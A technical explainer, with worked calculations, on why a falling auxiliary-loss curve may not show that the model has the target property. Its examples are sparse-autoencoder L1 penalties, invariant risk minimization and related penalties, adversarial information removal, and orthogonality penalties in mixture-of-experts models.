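# Testing whether an auxiliary loss produces the property it is meant to produce

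## What an auxiliary loss is and what a falling curve shows

Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters, step by step, so as to lower a number that researchers call the loss. The loss measures how badly the network does its main task, for instance how far its predicted labels lie from the correct ones. Researchers often want the network to have some further property that the main task does not require. They might want only a few of its internal units to be active at a time, because such a network is easier to inspect, or want its output to stay the same when someone rotates the input image. A common method is to express the property as a second number and add it to the first. That second number is an auxiliary loss, and the combined objective is

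$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda \, L_{\text{aux}}(\theta).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters and $\lambda$ is the weight of the auxiliary loss. At $\lambda = 0$ the auxiliary loss has no influence, and as $\lambda$ grows, training gives up more performance on the main task in return for a lower auxiliary loss. A regulariser, such as a penalty on the size of the parameters, is one kind of auxiliary loss. Four examples:

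- Sparsity: the sum of the absolute values of a layer's outputs, to make most of them zero.
- Orthogonality: $\|W^\top W - I\|^2$, to bring the columns of a weight matrix $W$ to right angles with one another.
- Invariance: the squared distance between the vectors that the model produces for two versions of the same input.
- Agreement with human explanations: the squared sensitivity of the prediction to parts of the input that a person has marked as irrelevant.

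Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, uses an objective of the last kind, with three terms. The "right answers" term is the ordinary classification error. The "right reasons" term sums the squared gradients of the model's log probabilities with respect to the marked inputs, which measure how much the prediction would change if those inputs changed slightly. The "regular" term penalises large parameters. Ross advises choosing the weight so that the first two terms have similar orders of magnitude.

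### Activations, probes, seeds and sparse autoencoders

Activations are the numbers a layer of a network outputs for a given input. A layer of 512 units outputs a vector of 512 activations, and a language model produces a new vector for every token (a word or piece of a word) it reads.

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a model's activations. If a probe can predict from the activations whether a film review is favourable, then the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it.

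A seed is the number that fixes the random choices of a training run, such as the starting values of the parameters. Runs that differ only in their seed produce somewhat different networks, and the spread between them shows how much of a result is due to chance. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained two small language models that differed only in their seed to see which findings recurred.

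The same researchers studied these models with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites an activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_j z_j d_j.$$

The $d_j$ are the dictionary vectors and $b$ is a constant offset. Each entry of the dictionary is a latent, and the non-negative number $z_j$ measures how strongly latent $j$ is active on this input. An encoder computes the $z_j$ from $x$, and a decoder computes the sum. In a dictionary of 4,096 latents, Bricken and colleagues found one that was active mainly on Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which that latent was active.

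L0 and L1 both measure how sparse the $z_j$ are on an input. L0 is the number of active latents, and L1 is the sum of their absolute activations. For activations of 3, 1, 0 and 0, L0 is 2 and L1 is 4. Researchers want L0 to be low, but *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) points out that they cannot train on it directly because it is not differentiable. Lowering the activation of 1 to 0.9 leaves L0 at 2, which gives training no slope to follow, but it lowers L1 to 3.9. The usual objective is therefore $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$, where the reconstruction error is the main task and the L1 penalty is the auxiliary loss.

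### Four claims in one

Suppose that a paper reports that its auxiliary loss worked, and prints a curve that goes down. The report runs together four claims:

1. The computed term (the number that the training code calculates on each batch of data) fell.
2. The computed term reflects the intended quantity, which it is supposed to estimate or bound.
3. A low value of the intended quantity means that the model has the target property.
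4. The target property causes the claimed benefit.

For an SAE, the computed term is the L1 penalty on one batch of activation vectors. The intended quantity is the average number of active latents over all the text. The target property is that each latent responds to one thing a person can name. One claimed benefit, listed by Bricken and colleagues, is that researchers can predictably change the model's behaviour by changing the value of a latent.

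A training curve plots the computed term against training steps, so it bears directly only on the first claim in the list. It also describes only one run at one weight. *Learning Sign Language Recognition under Label Noise* (2026) gives the values of an auxiliary loss in two configurations. With a weight of $\lambda = 25$, the loss fell from 4.99 to 1.56 over 80 passes through the data. With $\lambda = 1$, in a configuration where other loss terms dominated, it fell only from 5.16 to 3.65. Raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 25 in the second configuration did not improve the model. The word error rate rose from 21.4% to 23.8%, though this compares single runs.

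The computed term can also stay nearly constant while the intended quantity changes. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reports that training an SAE for twice as long with half as many latents changed L1 by less than 1%, while L0 fell by 30%. Anthropic took this as a reason for caution about L0, which can be unstable, rather than about L1. Either way, someone who saw only the L1 values would have missed the drop in L0, which the L1 penalty stands in for.

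A low value of the intended quantity doesn't guarantee the property either. An invariance loss reaches exactly zero if the model gives every input the same vector, but that vector contains no information about the input. *Molecular Property Prediction by Semantic-invariant Contrastive Learning* (2023) warns that putting too much weight on its similarity loss may similarly make the model produce identical vectors for different views of a molecule. At the largest weight tested, 0.1, the model did worse on three of four tasks than a model without the loss. This is consistent with the concern, though the worse predictions could have other causes.

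Ross says that the loss for human explanations should change a model's underlying behaviour, provided that the explanations it constrains describe that behaviour faithfully. Ross also notes that input gradients can be uninformatively small for examples far from the decision boundary, so a low "right reasons" term could mean that the model ignores the marked inputs, or merely that it is confident. Bricken and colleagues took sparsity as far as training language models in which only one unit was active at a time, but the units still responded to mixtures of unrelated text.

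Sometimes the quantity measured is very nearly the target property, so comparing it with and without the loss tests that property almost directly. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) uses an auxiliary loss to reactivate dictionary entries that have become inactive, and compares the number of active entries with and without the loss. Without it, the number drops substantially during training.

Whether the property causes the benefit depends on the data as well as the model. Garg and Liang (2020), in *Functional Regularization for Representation Learning*, give a simple example. The main task is to predict the sum $y = x_1 + \dots + x_d$, and the auxiliary task is to predict $x_1$ from a representation of the other coordinates. If all the coordinates are equal, the auxiliary task can yield exactly the representation that the main task needs. If they are independent draws from a standard normal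 distribution, the other coordinates carry no information about $x_1$, so training on the auxiliary task doesn't help with the main task. The auxiliary loss may still fall, because the expected squared error of a guess $g$ is then $1 + \mathbb{E}[g^2]$. A predictor that starts with random guesses improves steadily until it always guesses zero and its error is 1.

A real improvement can have a cause other than the hypothesised one. *ALOHA* (2019) reports gains from several auxiliary losses, including lower variance in the results, and then raises the question of whether they occurred for the hypothesised reasons or were a "merely naive result of regularization". In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) compared more than 200 SAEs on eight measures and found that gains on the usual proxies did not reliably improve practical performance. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) surveyed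 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*. They distinguish four outcomes besides the loss: whether an SAE recovers the intended structure, whether its latents have a clear meaning, whether the language model computes with them, and whether they are useful. They write that these outcomes can agree, but "their definitions do not imply agreement".

### Halving the activations and doubling the vectors

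The L1 penalty can be made arbitrarily small without changing anything else. Suppose an SAE has no limit on the length of its dictionary vectors. On some input two latents are active, with activations 3 and 1, and both dictionary vectors have length one. Without the constant offset, the reconstruction is $3d_1 + 1d_2$, the L1 penalty is 4 and L0 is 2.

Now halve every activation and double every dictionary vector. Halving the activations is easy: the encoder is a linear map followed by a step that sets negative values to zero, so halving its weights and biases halves everything that comes out. The new reconstruction is

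$$1.5\,(2d_1) + 0.5\,(2d_2) = 3d_1 + 1d_2,$$

which is what it was before. The penalty has dropped from 4 to 2. L0 is still 2, because half of a positive number is still positive. The same latents respond to the same inputs, and anyone who inspected them would find them exactly as interpretable or uninterpretable as they were. Do this twenty times and the penalty is below four millionths.

In general, as Lamsiyah and colleagues write it, $d_j z_j = (c\,d_j)(z_j/c)$ for any scale $c$. If $R$ is the reconstruction error and $P$ is the penalty for vectors of length one, then the objective for vectors of length $c$ is

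$$R + \frac{\lambda}{c} P.$$

This decreases whenever $c$ increases, so the objective has no minimum at any useful solution. An SAE with vectors of length $c$ and weight $\lambda$ has the same objective as one with vectors of length one and weight $\lambda/c$. As the vectors grow, the curve therefore falls while the auxiliary loss's pressure towards sparsity shrinks towards zero.

Fixing the length of the vectors prevents this. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) rescales every dictionary vector to length one after each training step, because otherwise the L1 loss "can be gamed by making the latents arbitrarily small". *PhysSAE* (2026) does the same, so that a larger activation always means a stronger presence of that direction. With the lengths fixed, halving the activations also halves the reconstruction. If the reconstruction in the example was perfect and the two vectors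 are at right angles, the squared error rises from 0 to $1.5^2 + 0.5^2 = 2.5$, while the penalty falls by $2\lambda$. A little shrinking can still lower the total loss, as Rajamanoharan and colleagues show, but it now makes the reconstruction worse.

Another fix, used by Anthropic, leaves the lengths free and changes the penalty by multiplying each activation by the length of its dictionary vector before summing. In the example, the penalty is $3 \times 1 + 1 \times 1 = 4$ before the rescaling and $1.5 \times 2 + 0.5 \times 2 = 4$ after it, so rescaling no longer lowers it. With this penalty, L1 and L0 fell together across runs with different values of the penalty weight $\lambda$, but by different amounts. In one layer of a four-layer model, raising $\lambda$ from 2 to 10 reduced L1 from 95 to 39, a factor of 2.4, and L0 from 264 to 26, a factor of about 10.

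*Dictionary Identification* (2009) already called a scaling constraint necessary, and *Dictionary Learning with Almost Sure Error Constraints* (2019) describes an upper bound on vector length as standard practice, since without one the problem becomes trivial. Penalties other than L1 have the same fault. *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (2025) shows that rescaling can make any smooth penalty with its minimum at zero arbitrarily small, and argues that a deeper decoder generally has the same weakness unless something restricts its parameters. Someone who adds a sparsity penalty to a new architecture may well need a new constraint to prevent this rescaling.

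### Why researchers rely on the curve, and what to check

The curve requires no extra computation, because the training code has to calculate the auxiliary loss anyway. The loss is differentiable, which is often why researchers use it in place of the intended quantity. The logs contain it for every run, including runs that nobody thought to examine more closely at the time.

The alternatives can be slow or unsatisfying. Bricken and colleagues looked for an easily measured indicator of whether an SAE was working and found none that satisfied them. A measure based on total information did not generally track how interpretable the latents seemed. They instead used a combination of manual inspection, how often latents were active, reconstruction error and toy models with known answers. SAEBench aims for each evaluation to finish within one to two hours per SAE, which is quick for a thorough test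 but far too slow to run at every training step. A single number also lets researchers search over settings in the ordinary way. Anthropic, for example, used the training loss as a "useful proxy" to work out how large a dictionary to train and for how long. The practitioner's post *my best guess at the important tricks for training 1l saes* ranks training tricks by L0 and by how well the language model performs on the SAE's reconstructions, but acknowledges that these may not capture how interpretable or useful the SAEs are. Such measures are reasonable for quick comparisons between similar runs.

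A researcher who wants to claim more than a fall in the auxiliary loss can run several checks, roughly in order of how much work they take. The first, done on paper before any training, is to look for changes to the model that would lower the loss without changing the target property, such as halving and doubling. After training, the researcher can compute the intended quantity itself on held-out data. The next check is to measure the target property independently, with a measure that played no part in training or model selection and has been shown to distinguish models with the property from models without it. Retraining with a random or irrelevant placebo target then tests whether the benefit depends on the real target, and varying $\lambda$ shows how the property and the benefit change as the weight rises. The last check is whether the loss and the property still agree under stronger optimisation,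 since Anthropic warned that the link between an SAE's loss and its usefulness is imperfect and may break down at sufficient scale.

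## Working out on paper what the loss rewards

A researcher can find many of an auxiliary loss's faults before training anything:

1. State the target property without mentioning the loss. "Changing the colour of the digit does not change the prediction" will do; "the invariance loss is low" will not, since it could never disagree with the training curve.
2. List every kind of model that makes the loss small, including models that nobody wants.
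3. Ask whether all of them have the property.

People who design a loss tend to check the converse of step 3, that a model with the property has a low loss. The converse must hold for training to work, but it does not imply that a model with a low loss has the property, as the rescaled SAE showed.

Almost every list of candidates should include a model with a constant output, a model that has only rescaled something, a model whose errors cancel in an average, and, if its auxiliary loss is already low, the model that ordinary training would have produced. A single low-loss model without the property disproves the general inference from low loss to the property. It does not show that training will produce that model, because that also depends on the main loss, the architecture and the optimiser. If the list contains no counterexample, the next step is to try to prove the inference. Trained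 losses rarely reach exactly zero, so a useful proof gives a numerical bound on the violation when the loss is below a given value.

### When a low loss does establish the property

A property is easiest to check when it is the quantity the loss penalises. If a researcher wants the squared norm of the weights to be below 10, and the loss penalises that squared norm, a final value of 8 shows that the weights have the property. Whether small weights also improve predictions on new data is a separate question.

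A loss can also put an upper bound on the violation. Suppose a model's output should hardly change when someone rotates the image. Let $D$ be the change in the output, the violation be the average of $|D|$, and the loss be the average of $D^2$. Because $(\mathbb{E}|D|)^2 \le \mathbb{E}[D^2]$, a loss of 0.0004 guarantees an average change of at most 0.02 on the images included in the average. The output could still change a lot on a few rare images. A model with a constant output rightly passes, but the bound does not cover the second part of the property, that the output should be informative. A bound is also useless if it is too loose, such as a bound of 3 on a quantity that can never exceed 1.

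Proper scoring rules are the standard sound choice when the property is an accurate probability. A loss for forecasts is a proper scoring rule if its expected value is lowest when the forecast equals the true probability, and strictly proper if it is lowest only there. Let an event have probability $p$ and let the model forecast $q$. The expected squared error is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2.$$

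The model cannot change $p(1-p)$, so it can lower its expected loss only by reducing $(q-p)^2$, the squared distance between its prediction and the true probability. The logarithmic loss is $-\log q$ if the event happens and $-\log(1-q)$ if it does not. Its expected value also splits into a fixed part and a part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, that is zero only at $q = p$.

The absolute error is not proper, though it looks just as reasonable. Its expected value is $p + (1-2p)q$, which is linear in $q$. For $p = 0.7$, the correct forecast of 0.7 has an expected error of 0.42, while a forecast of 1 has an expected error of 0.30. Training on it would therefore reduce the loss while making the forecasts overconfident.

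Even with a proper rule, the value of a single model's loss means little by itself. A squared error of 0.21 could come from perfect forecasts of events with probability 0.7, or from poor forecasts of events that were nearly certain. Comparing two models on the same data is more informative, because the one with the lower expected loss is closer to the true probabilities, in that rule's measure of distance. This is no longer guaranteed if the probabilities change in new data.

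### Beating an adversary lowers only a lower bound

Suppose a model's internal representation $Z$ should contain no information about an attribute $A$, such as the sex of a speaker. A common method is to train a second network, the adversary $q$, to predict $A$ from $Z$, and to train the main model to make the adversary fail.

The information left is the mutual information $I(Z;A) = H(A) - H(A \mid Z)$, the uncertainty about $A$ before anyone looks at $Z$ minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The adversary's average logarithmic loss is its cross-entropy, $\text{CE}(q)$. Since the logarithmic loss is a proper scoring rule, no adversary can push its cross-entropy below $H(A \mid Z)$, and therefore

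$$I(Z;A) \ge H(A) - \text{CE}(q).$$

The gap between the two sides is the average divergence between the adversary's forecasts and the true probabilities of $A$ given $Z$. Training lowers the right-hand side. The main model can do this by removing information about $A$ from $Z$, or by storing it in a form that the adversary decodes badly. The second method only widens the gap.

Suppose a representation consists of two numbers, $z_1$ and $z_2$, each independently $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and let $A$ be their product. Neither number alone is correlated with $A$, so a linear adversary can do no better than predicting 50% every time. Its cross-entropy is 1 bit and $H(A)$ is 1 bit, so the lower bound is zero. But the two numbers together determine $A$, and a classifier that can multiply them can predict $A$ without error. This is why a fresh, stronger classifier can recover an attribute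 that an adversary has supposedly removed.

The same inequality can soundly support the opposite claim, that $Z$ contains a lot of information about an attribute. If a predictor predicts a balanced binary attribute from $Z$ with a cross-entropy of 0.2 bits, then $Z$ contains at least 0.8 bits about it, however crude the predictor. A lower bound like this can show that a quantity is high, but a researcher needs an upper bound to show that it is low.

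Upper bounds on information do exist. If the encoder computes $Z$ from the input $X$ alone and adds random noise, then for any fixed distribution $r$,

$$I(Z;A) \le I(Z;X) \le \mathbb{E}_X\, \text{KL}\big(p(z \mid X)\,\|\,r(z)\big).$$

The left inequality holds because $Z$ can carry information about $A$ only through $X$. The right one holds because replacing the true distribution of $Z$ with $r$ never decreases the average divergence. If this loss falls to 0.1 bits, no classifier can extract more than 0.1 bits about $A$ from $Z$. However, the loss restricts all the information $Z$ retains about $X$, including what the main task needs.

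### The invariance penalty

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposed a penalty to stop models from relying on correlations that hold in the training data but not elsewhere. In the paper's example, most training photographs of cows show green pasture and most of camels show desert, so a classifier can do well by recognising the landscape. If the photographs come from several sources, called environments, the link between cows and pasture may be stronger in some than in others, while the link between cows and their shape stays the same. The penalty is meant to make the model use only the links that stay the same across environments.

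They define a representation $\varphi$ as invariant across environments if a single predictor on top of it is the best possible one in every environment. With squared or logistic loss, the best prediction corresponds to the conditional mean of the label, so this means that $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid \varphi(X) = z]$ is the same in all environments where $z$ occurs.

Checking this directly would mean solving a separate optimisation problem in each environment, inside the main one. The practical version, IRMv1, multiplies the model's whole output $f$ by a number $w$ and penalises the slope of the loss at $w = 1$:

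$$\sum_e \left[ L_e(f) + \lambda \left( \frac{\partial}{\partial w} L_e(w f)\Big|_{w=1} \right)^2 \right].$$

For a convex loss, a slope of zero means that scaling all the predictions by the same factor would not reduce the loss in that environment. Arjovsky and colleagues fixed $w$ at 1 to rule out one unwanted model. If the representation and the predictor were both free, a model could shrink the penalty by scaling the representation down and the predictor up, much as an SAE can shrink its activations.

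With the squared loss $\tfrac12(f - Y)^2$, the slope is $\mathbb{E}[f^2] - \mathbb{E}[fY]$, so the penalty is zero whenever $\mathbb{E}[f^2] = \mathbb{E}[fY]$ in each environment. That is one equation per environment, whereas invariance requires the prediction to be right on average at every value of the representation.

### A predictor with zero penalty that uses the colour

In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) carried out step 2 of the procedure for a problem small enough to solve by hand. The problem is a simplified version of Colored MNIST, the benchmark that Arjovsky and colleagues built by colouring images of handwritten digits red or green. The label $Y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The bit $X_1$ represents the digit's shape and differs from $Y$ with probability $\alpha$. The bit $X_2$ represents its colour and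 differs from $Y$ with probability $\beta$. Only $\beta$ varies between environments, so the target property is that the prediction does not depend on $X_2$.

The training environments have $(\alpha, \beta) = (0.1, 0.2)$ and $(0.1, 0.25)$. The test environment has $(0.1, 0.9)$, so the colour there usually points to the wrong label.

By symmetry it is enough to look at predictors that change sign when both bits do, and these all have the form $f = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$. Write $a = 1 - 2\alpha$ and $b = 1 - 2\beta$. Then $\mathbb{E}[f^2] = \mathbb{E}[fY]$ becomes

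$$w_1^2 + w_2^2 + 2 w_1 w_2 a b = w_1 a + w_2 b.$$

This has to hold for both training values of $b$, 0.6 and 0.5. Subtracting one equation from the other leaves $2 w_1 w_2 a = w_2$, so either $w_2 = 0$ or $w_1 = 1/(2a) = 0.625$.

If $w_2 = 0$, the solutions are the predictor that always outputs zero and the digit-only predictor $f = 0.8\,x_1$, which is the intended one. If $w_1 = 0.625$, then $w_2 = \pm 0.331$, and the predictor uses the colour. The solution with positive $w_2$, called the mixed predictor here, outputs 0.9557 when both bits are $+1$ and 0.2943 when the digit bit is $+1$ and the colour bit is $-1$. Reversing both bits reverses the sign of the output. The mixed predictor has the lowest training loss of the four solutions, so it minimises the IRMv1 objective as $\lambda$ goes to infinity.

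Its penalty is zero although its outputs are wrong in every environment:

| | $\beta = 0.2$ | $\beta = 0.25$ | $\beta = 0.9$ (test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True mean of $Y$ where it outputs 0.956 | 0.946 | 0.929 | 0 |
| True mean of $Y$ where it outputs 0.294 | 0.385 | 0.500 | 0.976 |
| $\mathbb{E}[f^2]$ | 0.698 | 0.665 | 0.235 |
| $\mathbb{E}[fY]$ | 0.698 | 0.665 | 0.235 |

The output is too high where the two bits agree and too low where they disagree. These errors cancel exactly when weighted by how often each case occurs and by the size of the output. They also cancel in the test environment, where they are very large, because with $w_1 = 0.625$ both sides of the equation equal $0.5 + 0.331\,b$ for every $b$. Computing the penalty on fresh data from the test environment would therefore not reveal the problem.

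The losses tell a different story:

| Predictor | Weight on colour | Loss, $\beta = 0.2$ | Loss, $\beta = 0.25$ | Loss, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.246 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Mixed | 0.331 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Digit-only | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

Kamath and colleagues report these losses, though the predictor they give for ordinary training actually has a loss of about 0.30 in the test environment. The losses rank in the same order either way. The model trained with the invariance penalty depends on the colour more than the one trained without it, and Kamath and colleagues found that this dependence grows steadily as $\lambda$ rises.

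One warning sign was that the ordinary predictor's penalty was already less than two millionths before the auxiliary loss was applied, because $\mathbb{E}[f^2]$ and $\mathbb{E}[fY]$ differed by only 0.0013 in each training environment.

Collecting more environments does not remove the mixed predictor from the list, because the slope for a fixed predictor is a linear function of $\beta$, and a linear function that is zero at two points is zero everywhere. More environments can only change which of the four solutions has the lowest training loss. According to Kamath and colleagues, the digit-only predictor has the lowest loss if the average $\beta$ is between 0.29 and 0.71, which means the colour is nearly useless in training.

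The mixed predictor exists only if $\alpha$ is below about 0.146 or above about 0.854. Colored MNIST, the benchmark used to support the method, has $\alpha = 0.25$. The penalty selects the digit-only predictor there, with a test loss of 0.375, compared with 0.985 for ordinary training. A researcher who tested the method only on Colored MNIST would therefore not have found this fault.

Experiments with trained networks partly support the analysis. Kamath and colleagues trained networks 100 times with random settings on each version of Colored MNIST. With $\alpha = 0.25$, IRMv1 clearly beat ordinary training on the test environment. In the problem case, it did about as well as ordinary training, whereas the exact solution would do worse. The failure became more visible when they gave the network separate branches for digit and colour, which is closer to the two-bit problem.

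### Where the penalty has a guarantee

Arjovsky and colleagues proved that their approach recovers the right predictor in a linear family of environments. In this family, the label is a linear function of some hidden variables plus independent noise, and the inputs are a linear mixture of those variables with others that may be correlated with the noise. Suppose a linear representation of rank $r$ on $d$ inputs has one linear predictor on top of it that is optimal in every training environment. If there are more than $d - r + d/r$ training environments, and they are in "linear general position" (roughly, each new environment rules out some further solutions), the predictor is invariant in all environments of the family.

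With 20 inputs, the theorem requires more than 12 environments for a representation of rank 10, and more than 39 for one of rank 1. As Arjovsky and colleagues note, it may overstate how many are needed. In simulations with 20 inputs and only three environments, IRMv1 recovered the true weights more accurately than ordinary training.

The theorem does not cover the two-bit problem, because flipping the sign of a bit is not the same as adding independent noise. Arjovsky and colleagues had no proof for nonlinear models. They conceded that a penalty based on linear predictors can be zero for a model that is not invariant, and asked whether the main loss would always rule out such models. It does not, because it selects the mixed predictor, which is one of them.

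Later results in favour of the penalty are empirical. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) applies it to text classification, with an actor cue as the shortcut, and measures how much the predictions depend on that cue. Every weight tested reduced the dependence compared with ordinary training. This is better evidence than a falling penalty because it measures the property more or less directly. At high weights, accuracy also fell. In one setting, raising $\lambda$ from 50 to 100 reduced sensitivity to the cue from 0.071 to 0.043 and accuracy from 0.734 to 0.709. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), summarising earlier studies, attributes the method's limited advantage in practice to its dependence on the sample size and on how common and how strong the spurious correlation is.

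### Two spurious features and two environments

In the failures described so far, the penalty was weaker than the definition of invariance. The definition can also be too weak for the purpose. Bae, Choi and Lee (2021), in *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization*, added a second spurious feature to Colored MNIST, a small patch in a corner of the image. In one training environment the colour disagreed with the label 10% of the time and the patch 20%, and in the other these rates were swapped. In the test environment both disagreed with the label 90% of the time, and IRMv1's accuracy was 13.4%.

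A calculation on paper suggests why. A model could follow the colour and the patch when they agree, and the digit when they do not. Swapping the error rates of the colour and the patch would not affect this model, so the combination of features it uses has the same relation to the label in both training environments. It therefore satisfies the full definition of invariance on the training data, not just the IRMv1 condition. It would be right 14.5% of the time in the test environment, and 94.5% of the time if the colour and the patch each disagreed with the label only 10% of the time. IRMv1 scored 93.5% in that easier setting. The similar scores do not prove that the networks computed this rule, but no check for invariance across the two training environments could have rejected it.

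Bae and colleagues also reduced the amount of data in the version with colour alone. The penalty was close to zero at every sample size, but accuracy with the colours reversed fell from 66.9% to 58.5% when they halved the training set.

### Other penalties on the same example

Because the two-bit problem takes only a few lines of arithmetic, it is a convenient first test for any new invariance penalty. The table gives the main quantity in each of five penalties, with two values where the quantity is separate for each training environment:

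| Quantity to be made small | Digit-only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Squared slope of the average loss (IRMv1) | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Average of the squared slopes for single examples | 0.230 and 0.230 | 0.091 and 0.109 |
| Difference in loss between the environments | 0 | 0.017 |
| Difference in $\mathbb{E}[fY]$ between the environments | 0 | 0.033 |
| Excess loss over the best predictor for that environment, given the same representation | 0 and 0 | 0.001 and 0.007 |

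*Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) squares the slope for each example before averaging. An average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average, so this is an upper bound on the IRMv1 penalty, though not on the departure from invariance. Here it is more than twice as large for the digit-only predictor as for the mixed one, because noisy labels produce steep slopes on single examples even when the average prediction is right. The full method also penalises variation in this quantity between environments, a term the table leaves out.

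V-REx is based on the difference in loss. *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation* (Cheng, 2026) calls V-REx more stable in practice than IRM. The difference in loss does distinguish the two predictors, but using it can also mean rejecting a good one. In another example from Arjovsky and colleagues, the label is $X_1$ plus noise whose variance is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. Predicting $X_1$ is correct in both environments, but the mean squared errors are 10 and 20.

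The penalty that compares covariances with the label comes from *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026), which proves that, in a linear construction with one spurious input, the penalty equals a positive constant times the squared weight on that input. The weight vector has length one, so shrinking all the weights together cannot lower the penalty, and a zero penalty means that the model ignores the spurious input. The argument is sound, but it depends on there being only one such input. With two, such as the colour and the patch of Bae and colleagues, the difference between the covariances is proportional to the weight on the colour minus the weight on the patch, so it is zero whenever the two weights are equal.

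*diffIRM* (2025) measures how much the shared predictor's error exceeds that of a predictor fitted to each environment separately. If the fitted predictors are the best possible, an excess of zero means that the shared one is optimal in every environment. In practice the code has to train the fitted predictors, and poor training raises their error, so the computed excess is a lower bound on the true one. A low value can therefore result from poorly trained fitted predictors, just as an adversary can fail because it was poorly trained.

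Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments*, establish the most about what their penalty guarantees. They work with a single data set and want the model's mean squared error to be the same at every level of its prediction. They prove that the penalty is zero exactly when this holds. They also prove that the whole objective is an upper bound on the worst error over a family of reweighted data sets, after subtracting a term that grows with the size of the reweighting. The family changes how often each level of prediction occurs but not the relation between inputs and label, so it doesn't include a change like the reversed colours.

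They also say explicitly that passing their test for the property does not establish that a predictor is causal. If the inputs and the label are jointly Gaussian, ordinary least squares has a penalty of zero and the lowest error, so it minimizes the total loss at every $\lambda$, even when it relies on inputs that the label causes. Their guarantees also cover only the exact penalty, which is not differentiable. To train neural networks, they replace it with a smooth approximation, whose error the theory does not control.

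## Checking that the intended quantity fell

A proof that a low loss implies the property is only useful if the quantity in the proof is actually low in the trained model. A training curve often can't show this. The logged number may include the weight, come from a handful of examples, or describe a different part of the network from the one the claim concerns. Checking takes five steps:

1. Log the auxiliary loss without its weight.
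2. Compute it again on held-out data, with the network in evaluation mode.
3. Compare the result with runs at $\lambda = 0$, using several seeds for each setting.
4. If training used an estimate, compute the exact quantity offline.
5. Measure the quantity in the part of the model that the claim concerns: the weights, the activations or the outputs.

Many programs log the product $\lambda L_{\text{aux}}$. If a schedule lowers $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.05 while the auxiliary loss rises from 2 to 3, the logged value falls from 0.2 to 0.15. Including $\lambda$ also makes runs with different weights hard to compare. *ERMoE* (2025), which uses an orthogonality penalty in an image classifier, chose its weight by finding the lowest "combined validation loss" over values of $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.01. If this means the weighted sum of the two losses, the same network would score worse at a higher $\lambda$.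 With a classification loss of 2 and an orthogonality loss of 100, it would score 2.001 at $\lambda = 10^{-5}$ and 3 at $\lambda = 0.01$. Plotting the classification loss and the unweighted orthogonality loss separately avoids this problem.

Evaluation mode matters because many networks compute something different during training. Dropout, for example, sets randomly chosen activations to zero in training and scales up the others. At a dropout rate of one half, it halves L0 on average but leaves the average L1 unchanged, because it doubles the surviving activations. L0 measured during training would therefore make the network look twice as sparse as it is in use. Held-out data matter because a model can, for instance, learn to be invariant only on its training images. A penalty on the weights alone doesn't depend on data, so step 2 doesn't change its value.

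The comparison with $\lambda = 0$ shows whether the auxiliary loss made any difference, since the main loss alone may lower the term, or the term may start low. It should also go in a particular direction. Suppose one run uses weight $\lambda_1$ and ends with task loss $T_1$ and auxiliary loss $A_1$, and another uses a larger weight $\lambda_2$ and ends with $T_2$ and $A_2$. If each run reaches the minimum of its own objective, then

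$$T_1 + \lambda_1 A_1 \le T_2 + \lambda_1 A_2 \quad\text{and}\quad T_2 + \lambda_2 A_2 \le T_1 + \lambda_2 A_1.$$

Adding these gives $(\lambda_2 - \lambda_1)(A_2 - A_1) \le 0$, so $A_2 \le A_1$. With perfect optimisation, a larger weight cannot raise the auxiliary loss on the training data. Real training doesn't reach the exact minimum, and chance can reverse a small effect, but a large and steady rise needs an explanation.

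### A penalty that raised its own target

*Geometric Regularization in MoEs* (Kim, 2026) found such a rise in mixture-of-experts models. In these models, a layer contains several sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. To encourage the experts to do different things, researchers can penalise them for having similar weights.

Kim trained models of about 130 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories. Each model had six layers with eight experts per layer, two of which processed each token. The auxiliary loss flattens one weight matrix from each expert into a vector, takes the cosine between each pair of vectors, and sums the squares. Weight overlap is the average of these squared cosines. Activation overlap is the average squared cosine between the outputs of the two experts the router selected for a token. Both are 0 when the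 vectors are at right angles and 1 when they point in the same or opposite directions.

Kim tested seven values of $\lambda$ and gives the overlaps for five:

| $\lambda$ | Weight overlap | Activation overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000543 | 0.572 |
| 0.001 | 0.000752 | 0.581 |
| 0.01 | 0.00116 | 0.577 |
| 0.1 | 0.00204 | 0.593 |
| 0.2 | 0.00278 | 0.564 |

Weight overlap more than doubled at $\lambda = 0.01$ and was five times the baseline at $\lambda = 0.2$. A poor estimate can't explain this, because the loss in each layer is exactly 28 times the weight overlap (eight experts form 28 pairs).

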